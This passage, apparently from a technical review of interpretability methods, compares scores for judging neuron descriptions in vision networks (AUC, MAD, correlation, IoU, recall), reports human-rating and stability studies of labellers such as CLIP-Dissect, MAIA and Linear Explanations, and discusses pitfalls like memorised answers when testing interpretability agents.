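|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.974 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.9975 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.99975 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

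For a rare concept, nearly all the images that AUC uses for comparison neither show the concept nor activate the neuron, so the few active images that the description wrongly leaves out have little effect on the score. MAD has the same problem, since a few active images hardly change the average of thousands of inactive ones.

Recall cannot detect an overly general description, however common or rare the concept is, because adding labels never lowers it. Correlation also fails to detect one when half the images come from the neuron's top activations, as in the score that Bills and colleagues used. The few random images rarely include any that the description wrongly covers. In the simulation of this method, the score fell in only 2.7% of trials when the concept appeared in 0.1% of images.

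### Picking out the correct description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also tested the scores on neurons with known concepts, mostly output neurons. They paired every neuron with every candidate description, scored all the pairs and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. The result is itself an AUPRC, which is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every wrong one and close to 0 if the order is random.

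The first two columns below are for one ImageNet classifier. The first uses its 1,000 classes, and the second adds 400 broader categories as both neurons and descriptions. The last column is the average over all ten experiments.

| Score | 1,000 classes | With broader categories | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.867 |
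| F1 or IoU | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.804 |
| CoSy's AUC | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.757 |
| MAD | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.695 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.672 |

When the candidate descriptions are only the 1,000 classes, almost any score works, because a wrong description names a different object, much like the random names in CoSy's own checks. MAD and recall perform far worse when the candidates include both "beagle" and "dog", probably for opposite reasons. A dog neuron responds strongly to beagles, so "beagle" gets a high MAD for it, possibly higher than the correct names of less responsive neurons. For a beagle neuron, "dog" has perfect recall even though it is too general.

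MAD's result may understate CoSy's performance. This experiment compares scores across neurons, so the missing division by the standard deviation could matter here. CoSy's AUC also did well where concepts were common. On one of the two sets of bird-concept neurons, it scored 0.896, slightly above correlation's 0.888.

Correlation's top ranking deserves some scrutiny because Oikarinen and Weng had already used it to evaluate their labeller, Linear Explanations. But it came first or joint first in five of the ten experiments and never lower than third, and the simulations support it independently of any particular network. IoU had more of a built-in advantage, because the "correct" concept for the two sets of hidden neurons in the deletion and addition tests was the one with the highest IoU.

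### What a passing score can still get wrong

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng describe their two checks as necessary but not sufficient, because cosine similarity passes both and still has a flaw. They added 1 to every activation of the bird-concept neurons, which the next layer of a network could easily cancel out. In the matching experiment, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for all the other scores stayed the same. They therefore recommend correlation over cosine similarity.

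An average above 90% can also include a failure. F1 and IoU fell after deletions for only 57% of a scene classifier's output neurons.

Even a good formula needs accurate labels for which images match a description. For hidden neurons, researchers rarely have these labels for every concept and usually rely on a model such as SigLIP to estimate them. In the experiment with broader categories, replacing the true labels with SigLIP's estimates lowered correlation's result from 0.94 to 0.70. Hidden neurons may also differ systematically from the output neurons that dominate these experiments. None of these scores measures how the neuron affects the network's output.

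### Why generated examples favour narrow descriptions

Generated images show whether a concept activates the neuron, but not what else activates it. If CoSy tests "dog" on the pets neuron, all 50 generated dogs will activate it. "Pet" would produce a mixture of dogs and cats, which would also activate it, so the correct description can't score higher than the narrow one. If the neuron responds somewhat more to dogs than to cats, "dog" will have a higher MAD than "pet".

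A labeller that searches for high activations tends to find such narrow descriptions. For one neuron in DINOv3, other labellers produced "chicken" and LINE produced "hen". Zaigrajew and colleagues regard "hen" as more precise, but pictures of hens can't show whether the neuron also responds to roosters. They acknowledge that CoSy may favour specific concepts and that neither of CoSy's scores passes both checks. Partly for this reason, they added the correlation test on real photographs.

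A neuron that responds to unrelated things is an extreme case, since naming any one of them is enough for a high score. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* describes a "snowy mountain" neuron that activated on 95% of matching photographs and 53% of others. If one photograph in 100 showed a snowy mountain, the label would have a precision of 95% but a recall of only about 2%, which such a test can miss.

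Switching CoSy to IoU would not alone solve the problem. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to sea lions. CoSy's second list has a 1 for each of the 50 generated sea lions, but a 0 for each of the 50 real ones among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The neuron activates on all 100, so the correct description gets an IoU of only 0.5. For a neuron that responds to all dogs, the correct description would score less than 0.01, because nearly 6,000 of the photographs show dogs.

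AUC and MAD suit CoSy's data because a few unlabelled sea lions among the control images hardly affect them. For the same reason, they barely penalise a description that leaves out part of what the neuron responds to. In both cases, some images that activate the neuron are wrongly counted as lacking the concept, and the formulas treat them the same way.

### Combining generated and real examples

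Every remedy that *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes adds information about the other images. One is to measure precision on generated examples and recall on existing data, then combine them into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL. People could measure recall with little effort, because they would only need to look at images that activate the neuron.

Puri and colleagues do something similar for language models with FADE, but keep the scores separate instead of combining them, which makes it easier to see what is wrong with a description. For one feature, the description captured the main concept, but low Purity, which FADE measures on ordinary text, showed that the feature also responded to other things.

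Another remedy is to have a model estimate how well every image, including the controls, matches the description. The sea lions among the controls would then be labelled correctly, which would make a score such as correlation usable. People could judge the images instead, but most images don't contain a given concept, so labelling them all is expensive and noisy. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced this cost about thirtyfold in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also titled *Beyond Top Activations*) by choosing which images to show people.

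A third possibility is to combine two scores with opposite weaknesses. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tried the harmonic mean of recall and CoSy's AUC, which is high only if both are high. This combined score fell for 97% of output neurons after deletions and almost 100% after additions. For hidden neurons, the figures were 100% and 87%. With true labels, it also picked out correct descriptions well, with a result of 0.889 on the classes and broader categories. With SigLIP's estimates, however, the result was 0.008, far below the 0.544 for CoSy's AUC alone. A combination can therefore pass both checks and still work poorly with imperfect labels.

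### A worked case: the snow neuron labelled "husky"

A description can be too general and too specific at once. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 if an image contains snow and 0 if it doesn't. Its most activating images happen to show huskies in snow, so a labeller calls it "husky". The label is too specific because it leaves out every snowy scene without a husky, and too general because it includes huskies on grass.

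Similar mistakes occur. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* gives the example of a neuron for cartons that could be mislabelled "cat" because cats like to sit in them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes an ImageNet classifier that predicts "hummingbird" for pictures of a bird feeder with no bird. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a classifier was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It predicted "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

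Suppose that the correct label for a neuron is "snow", that 200 of 10,000 control photographs contain snow, and that an image generator puts 45 of its 50 huskies in snow. Counting ties as half, "husky" gets an AUC of 0.94 and a MAD of 6.3, while "snow" gets 0.99 and 7.0. "Snow" scores slightly higher, but without that comparison, an AUC of 0.94 would look like strong evidence for "husky". If all 50 huskies were in snow, the two labels would tie.

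Real photographs would expose the error. If the 10,000 controls include ten huskies, four of them in snow, then "husky" has a precision of 0.4 and a recall and IoU of 0.02, while "snow" scores 1 on all three.

Generated images could expose it too, if they separated the dog from its usual background:

| Generated images | Activation | AUC against the control photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies, 45 of 50 in snow | mostly 1 | 0.94 |
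| Huskies on grass or indoors | 0 | 0.49 |
| Snow without a husky | 1 | 0.99 |

The second row shows that a husky isn't enough to activate the neuron, and the third shows that it isn't necessary. The snow scenes are useful only as a separate group, because adding 50 of them to the 10,000 control photographs would lower the AUC for "husky" by only about 0.002. Comparing huskies in snow with similar snow scenes without a husky would give an AUC of 0.5, because the dog makes no difference to the neuron's activation.

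Sometimes the image generator separates the two even when the prompt doesn't request it, as it did for the spider-web neuron in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* that other labellers called "spider". Whether CoSy detects this kind of mistake therefore depends partly on what the generator tends to put in the background.

Prompts that ask for a picture without something are unreliable. *ASPIRE* (2023) reports that a prompt for a dog sled without a dog often produces the same picture as before, because Stable Diffusion tends to ignore the negation. Prompts such as "a husky on a sandy beach" and "an empty ski slope" should work better, since they describe what should be in the picture.

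Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE's labels by editing real photographs, which avoids some of this difficulty. *ASPIRE* also removes objects or changes backgrounds to find out what a classifier relies on. Removing the husky from a snowy photograph would leave the snow neuron's activation at 1, and the label would fail. Replacing the snow with grass and keeping the husky would lower the activation to 0.

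## Whether the rankings agree with human judges and survive repetition

Human judgements are a useful check on the rankings from generated images because people can decide whether a photograph shows a husky without an image generator or a language model. Oikarinen and colleagues ran this check on five labellers: CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and Linear Explanations. Each labeller described 100 random neurons in the last block of ResNet50 and 100 in a late layer of ViT-B/16. The researchers scored each description by estimating, across all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the correlation between the neuron's activations and people's judgements of whether the described concept was present.

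### Why the top images are not enough

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from the images that activate it most. They set the activation of each neuron in ResNet50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every validation image. The 15 most activating images, which are all that MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect on average. The top 100, which CLIP-Dissect relies on, accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images accounted for 31%.

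The labeller Linear Explanations is designed to fit a neuron's whole range of activations. SigLIP first estimates the probability that each image shows each concept on a list. The labeller then searches for a weighted sum of a few concepts, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", that predicts the activations with the smallest squared error. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would improve the fit too little. One neuron in ResNet50 responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also responded more weakly to dog-like animals, which a labeller given only the top images would have missed.

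In the human study, Linear Explanations could use only one concept per neuron.

### How the estimated cost fell from $108,000 to $720

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 15 photographs at a time and selected those that contained the described concept. Each set cost six cents. At that price, rating all 50,000 photographs three times would cost $600 per description, and the study had 1,000 descriptions.

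Rating a small random sample doesn't work for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one photograph in 1,000, a random 90 photographs have only a 9% chance of including it. Oikarinen and colleagues instead chose photographs with a probability roughly proportional to

|a × c|,

where a is the neuron's activation and c is SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They gave each chosen photograph a weight that corrected for how likely it was to be chosen. In trials, this achieved the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the photographs.

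The workers' mistakes were another problem. In a trial with five clear concepts, such as "lizard", 13% of ratings were wrong. At that rate, a concept that appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs would get about 6,500 false sightings from a single rater. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with Bayes' rule:

P(present) = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀),

where π is the probability that the concept is present before anyone looks, and L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of getting these ratings if it is present or absent. With π set to 1%, two "yes" ratings raise the probability to only 31%. Using SigLIP's estimate as π reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

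The final study used 90 photographs and two raters per description, at 72 cents each and $720 in total. Without the two savings, the same accuracy would have cost an estimated $108,000 (30 × 5 × $720).

Using SigLIP's estimate for π gives the estimate so much influence that two people's ratings can't outweigh it when it is extreme. The researchers limited π to between 0.1% and 99.9%. At the lower limit, two "yes" ratings raise the probability to just 4%, and at the upper limit, two "no" ratings lower it only to 96%. Since Linear Explanations learns from SigLIP, the results with π fixed at 1% are a fairer test.

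### What the raters found

The table gives average correlations with their standard errors. "Ratings only" means π was 1% for every photograph, although SigLIP still helped choose the photographs.

| Labeller | ResNet50: ratings only | ResNet50: with SigLIP | ViT-B/16: ratings only | ViT-B/16: with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.211 ± 0.010 | 0.151 ± 0.018 | 0.238 ± 0.022 |
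| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 ± 0.013 | 0.182 ± 0.010 | 0.123 ± 0.016 | 0.186 ± 0.020 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 ± 0.013 | 0.166 ± 0.011 | 0.067 ± 0.015 | 0.090 ± 0.017 |
| INVERT | 0.126 ± 0.009 | 0.164 ± 0.006 | 0.077 ± 0.016 | 0.121 ± 0.021 |
| MAIA | 0.122 ± 0.013 | 0.131 ± 0.009 | 0.094 ± 0.017 | 0.152 ± 0.021 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column, but its lead is less secure than that suggests. On ratings only, it leads the runner-up by about 1.2 standard errors on each network. Averaged over both networks, it leads CLIP-Dissect by nearly two standard errors.

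The choice of score also helps Linear Explanations. For a description with one concept, the method minimises squared error, which is nearly the same as maximising the correlation that the study measures. INVERT similarly optimises AUC, which CoSy uses as a score. Correlation is still a well-supported choice, because it reliably falls when a description is too general or too specific. Oikarinen and Weng also helped to develop three of the five labellers, including the two with the highest averages.

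All the correlations are low, partly because one concept is rarely enough to describe a neuron. In a separate test with SigLIP instead of people, a version of Linear Explanations trained on class labels scored 0.18 on ResNet50 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. That gain is larger than any gap between labellers on ResNet50 in the human study.

### Comparison with the rankings from generated images

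On ResNet50, CoSy found no clear difference between CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. Their human ratings also differ little. Describe-and-Dissect leads INVERT by two standard errors when only the ratings are used, but the gap almost disappears with SigLIP's estimates.

CoSy and the human ratings rank INVERT and CLIP-Dissect in opposite orders on ViT-B/16. INVERT scored higher in both CoSy comparisons, clearly so in 2024, while the human ratings put CLIP-Dissect ahead by about two standard errors. The neurons came from different parts of the network, which may partly explain the difference. INVERT also benefits from CoSy's use of AUC, which the human ratings don't use. Describe-and-Dissect came last of the three in both tests, though a bug in its code lowered its CoSy score on this model.

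When Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to choose labelling methods for the human study, MILAN scored lowest of the eight single-concept methods on both networks. Image generation therefore does not fully explain MILAN's poor results on CoSy.

The researchers conclude that SigLIP can reliably replace human judges because the ranking of the labellers stayed stable. All five labellers kept the same order on ViT-B/16, but on ResNet50, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second on ratings only.

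Rankings based on SigLIP can also conflict with each other. On the last block of ResNet50, Oikarinen and colleagues' correlations with SigLIP put CLIP-Dissect first, INVERT second and Describe-and-Dissect third. Zaigrajew and colleagues got the opposite order for the same layer, and in both cases the gap between first and third was far larger than chance would explain. Zaigrajew and colleagues used SigLIP's similarity scores, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues converted the scores into calibrated probabilities. These probabilities are near zero for most photographs, so the correlation depends mainly on the few that show the concept. Similarity scores vary across all photographs, which may favour broader descriptions. Differences in word lists could also matter.

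Human judges can also disagree with each other if they see different images. Bai and colleagues showed workers the ten images that most activated each ResNet50 neuron and asked them to compare descriptions from four labellers. The workers chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best 51% of the time and CLIP-Dissect's 23% of the time. The study that covered all activations found no such large lead. The images may not be the only reason, because Bai and colleagues also included neurons from earlier layers. But a labeller that writes detailed captions for top images has an advantage when people see only those images.

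### MAIA's cost and failed runs

Each MAIA description for ResNet50 cost about 65 cents to produce, nearly as much as having people score it. Yet MAIA came last on ResNet50 and third on ViT-B/16. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that descriptions from labellers built on language models are often too specific and vary more in quality.

MAIA failed to return a description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet50 neurons and 20 of the 100 ViT-B/16 neurons, and the researchers had to run it again. Its published scores therefore don't reflect how often a first attempt fails.

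MAIA is also slow. Labelling all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet50 layer would take about 255 hours on one graphics card, compared with one hour for Linear Explanations and five minutes for CLIP-Dissect. To save money, the researchers first tried three open vision-language models in MAIA, but these wrote code that didn't run, lost track of images in long prompts and accepted only one image at a time. The final runs used GPT-4o from August 2024. A current model might fail much less often.

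### Why human descriptions make a poor answer key

Another way to use human judgement is to compare a labeller's wording with descriptions people have written for the same neurons. MILANNOTATIONS, the set of human descriptions used to train MILAN, seems ideal for this. Bai and colleagues tried this comparison on 103 neurons in ResNet-152, choosing only those for which at least two of the three annotators had written similar descriptions.

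They measured similarity in three ways. CLIP and MPNet each turn a text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, while BERTScore matches the texts word by word. As a control, they scored a "labeller" that describes every neuron as "depictions".

| Description | CLIP | MPNet | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
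| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| The annotators, compared with each other | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

"Depictions" scored higher than every real labeller on all three measures, although it gives no information about any neuron. In the last block alone, Describe-and-Dissect scored slightly higher than "Depictions" on CLIP and BERTScore.

The last row helps explain the result. The annotators often described the same neuron in very different ways, and a vague word can be moderately similar to all of their descriptions. On MPNet, "depictions" was twice as similar to the annotators' descriptions as those descriptions were to one another.

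The ranking of the real labellers is no more trustworthy. CLIP-Dissect comes last on two measures and first on the third, while Describe-and-Dissect comes first on those two and last on the third. Asking people whether a photograph contains a lizard avoids these problems, because they don't have to work out what the neuron does or choose the same words.

### How many images a score needs

Even a suitable score can be wrong if it comes from too few images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how quickly several scores settle as the number of images grows. For AUC, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

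r = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)N) ),

where N is the number of images and ρ is the share that show the concept. The following numbers of images would guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence:

| Share of images with the concept | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 8,200 |
| 1% | 75,000 |
| 0.1% | 740,000 |

The ImageNet validation set has only 50,000 images, and each class makes up 0.1% of them. CoSy can generate more pictures of a rare concept, but with its usual 50, the same formula guarantees only that the AUC is within 0.19 of its true value. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would take about 750 pictures. These are worst cases, and actual errors are usually much smaller. When Yan and colleagues tested output neurons in ResNet50, AUC settled much faster than in their simulations, probably because those neurons separate their classes so well.

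In simulations where the concept appeared in 0.1% of images, IoU and recall stabilized much faster than AUC and precision. (Yan and colleagues swap the names of recall and precision.) IoU and recall are estimated from more images because both count every image that activates the neuron, which was 5% of images in the simulations.

Accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the description agree, settled fastest. But it is a poor way to tell a good description from an empty one when the concept is rare. The simulated concept had an accuracy of 95.1%, and a description that fitted no images would have scored 95.0%.

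#### What the guarantee covers

Yan and colleagues also prove that, with enough images, a labeller's chosen description will score almost as well as the best candidate. The gap is at most 2r, where r is calculated with δ divided by the number of candidates. The proof assumes a finite list of candidates and images drawn independently at random from those the network will encounter.

For rare concepts, this guarantee is too weak to be useful. Suppose a labeller uses AUC to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 class names with the 50,000 validation images. At 95% confidence, the guarantee allows the chosen name's AUC to be about 0.65 lower than the best name's. Even if the best name had an AUC of 1, the chosen name would be guaranteed only 0.35, which is below chance. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover MAIA or LINE, which have no fixed list of candidates. Even when a labeller does have a list,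 the best candidate on it may be a poor description.

### Whether a labeller gives the same answer twice

To test stability, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original images. Each was the same size as the original, but they drew the images with replacement, so some appeared several times and about 37% didn't appear at all. On average, five or six of a neuron's top 15 images would be missing from each new dataset. They ran two labellers on every dataset and counted how often each returned its most common answer:

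| Labeller | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |
| Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |

CLIP-Dissect changed its answer in a third to a half of the runs. Some of these changes may be harmless, because the count treats near-synonyms as different answers. Its descriptions also varied with the size of the dataset. As Yan and colleagues increased it from 100 to 50,000 images, the descriptions of one neuron included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

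A method can give consistent descriptions that are still wrong. Network Dissection returned the same concept 91% of the time on ViT-B/16, but in Oikarinen and colleagues' test with SigLIP, its descriptions of neurons in that network had an average correlation of only 0.03. CLIP-Dissect was much less stable on ViT-B/16 but scored 0.18. The stability and correlation tests may not have used the same neurons, but the contrast is large. A labeller with a limited vocabulary may return the same poor label every time because its vocabulary contains no better one.

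Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of descriptions that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs, instead of a single description. For CLIP-Dissect, a set covering only 90% of runs contained about three concepts on ResNet50 and six on ViT-B/16. The extra runs need little computation because the network processes each image only once. In one test, 100 runs increased CLIP-Dissect's running time by about 30%. Repeating MAIA 100 times would bring no such saving and would cost about $65 per neuron.

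Yan and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the correct concept. The bound holds only if the correct concept is among the candidates and outscores every other candidate by a fixed margin. With 1,000 class names, 50,000 images and AUC as the score, that margin would have to be about 0.65 to keep the chance of error in a single run below 5%. The scores of competing labels such as "beagle" and "dog" will rarely differ by that much.

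The proof also treats the runs as independent, although all 100 datasets come from the same images. If every husky in the original collection is in snow, the same will be true in every new dataset, and a labeller could call a snow neuron "husky" in all 100 runs. The published formula also seems to contain a mistake, as it gives no guarantee when every run returns the same concept.

### Pitfalls in testing agents

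A further problem with interpretability agents is that the language model inside them may have memorised the answer or may guess it. When Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's conclusions with published analyses of circuits, Claude had memorised one of the answers. GPT-5, which judged whether the agent's answers matched the published ones, also showed signs of recalling it.

It was easy to miss that Claude recognised the task, because it didn't say so during the analysis and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms. It also didn't reproduce the published answer perfectly, so an imperfect score is no evidence that a model hasn't seen the answers.

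For another circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude made a close guess from only the name of the task and one example sentence. A match with the published answer therefore doesn't show that the agent learned anything from its experiments.

The published answers for that circuit were also open to dispute. The original study had labeled 40 attention heads as fetching the correct object. Haklay and colleagues tested those heads on 500 examples and found that some didn't do so consistently.

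Comparing only final answers also hides how an agent reached them. The agent ran an average of 14 experiments per component, often with new sentences that it wrote to test its ideas. A simpler system gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked it for an explanation in one attempt. The two scored about equally, so either the extra experiments added little or the test couldn't detect what they added.

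To score how well a system had grouped attention heads by function without relying on published answers, Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two heads. If the heads do the same job, the model's output should barely change. On five tasks, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groupings between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The agent's scores also varied considerably from run to run. This test can reveal a bad grouping, but it can't show whether the description of a group is correct.

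#### Which pitfalls affect artificial neurons

Except for FIND's weaker concept neurons, artificial neurons mostly don't have disputed answers. MAIA's artificial neurons take their concepts from MILANNOTATIONS, but disagreements among its annotators don't affect the correct answers. A neuron built to detect stripes does so even if "stripes" was a poor description of the real neuron that inspired it.

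Memorised answers could affect results on MAIA's artificial neurons as well as on FIND, because both sets are public. Researchers could check for this by scrambling the activations that an agent receives, as Haklay and colleagues did with their experimental results. If the agent still found the right concept, it would be relying on something other than the evidence.

How much an agent can guess depends on the information it starts with. An agent that chooses its own inputs for a FIND concept neuron starts with no hint about the concept. SAIA started with the information that a classifier detected vases, so flowers would be a natural guess for what else the classifier depends on. Asking the agent for an answer before it runs any experiments would show how accurate guessing alone is.

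Repeated runs are more informative on artificial neurons because researchers can check the descriptions against a known answer. On a real neuron, ten identical descriptions could all be wrong in the same way. However, results on artificial neurons can still vary between runs, and a score based on final descriptions still does not measure how the agent reached them.
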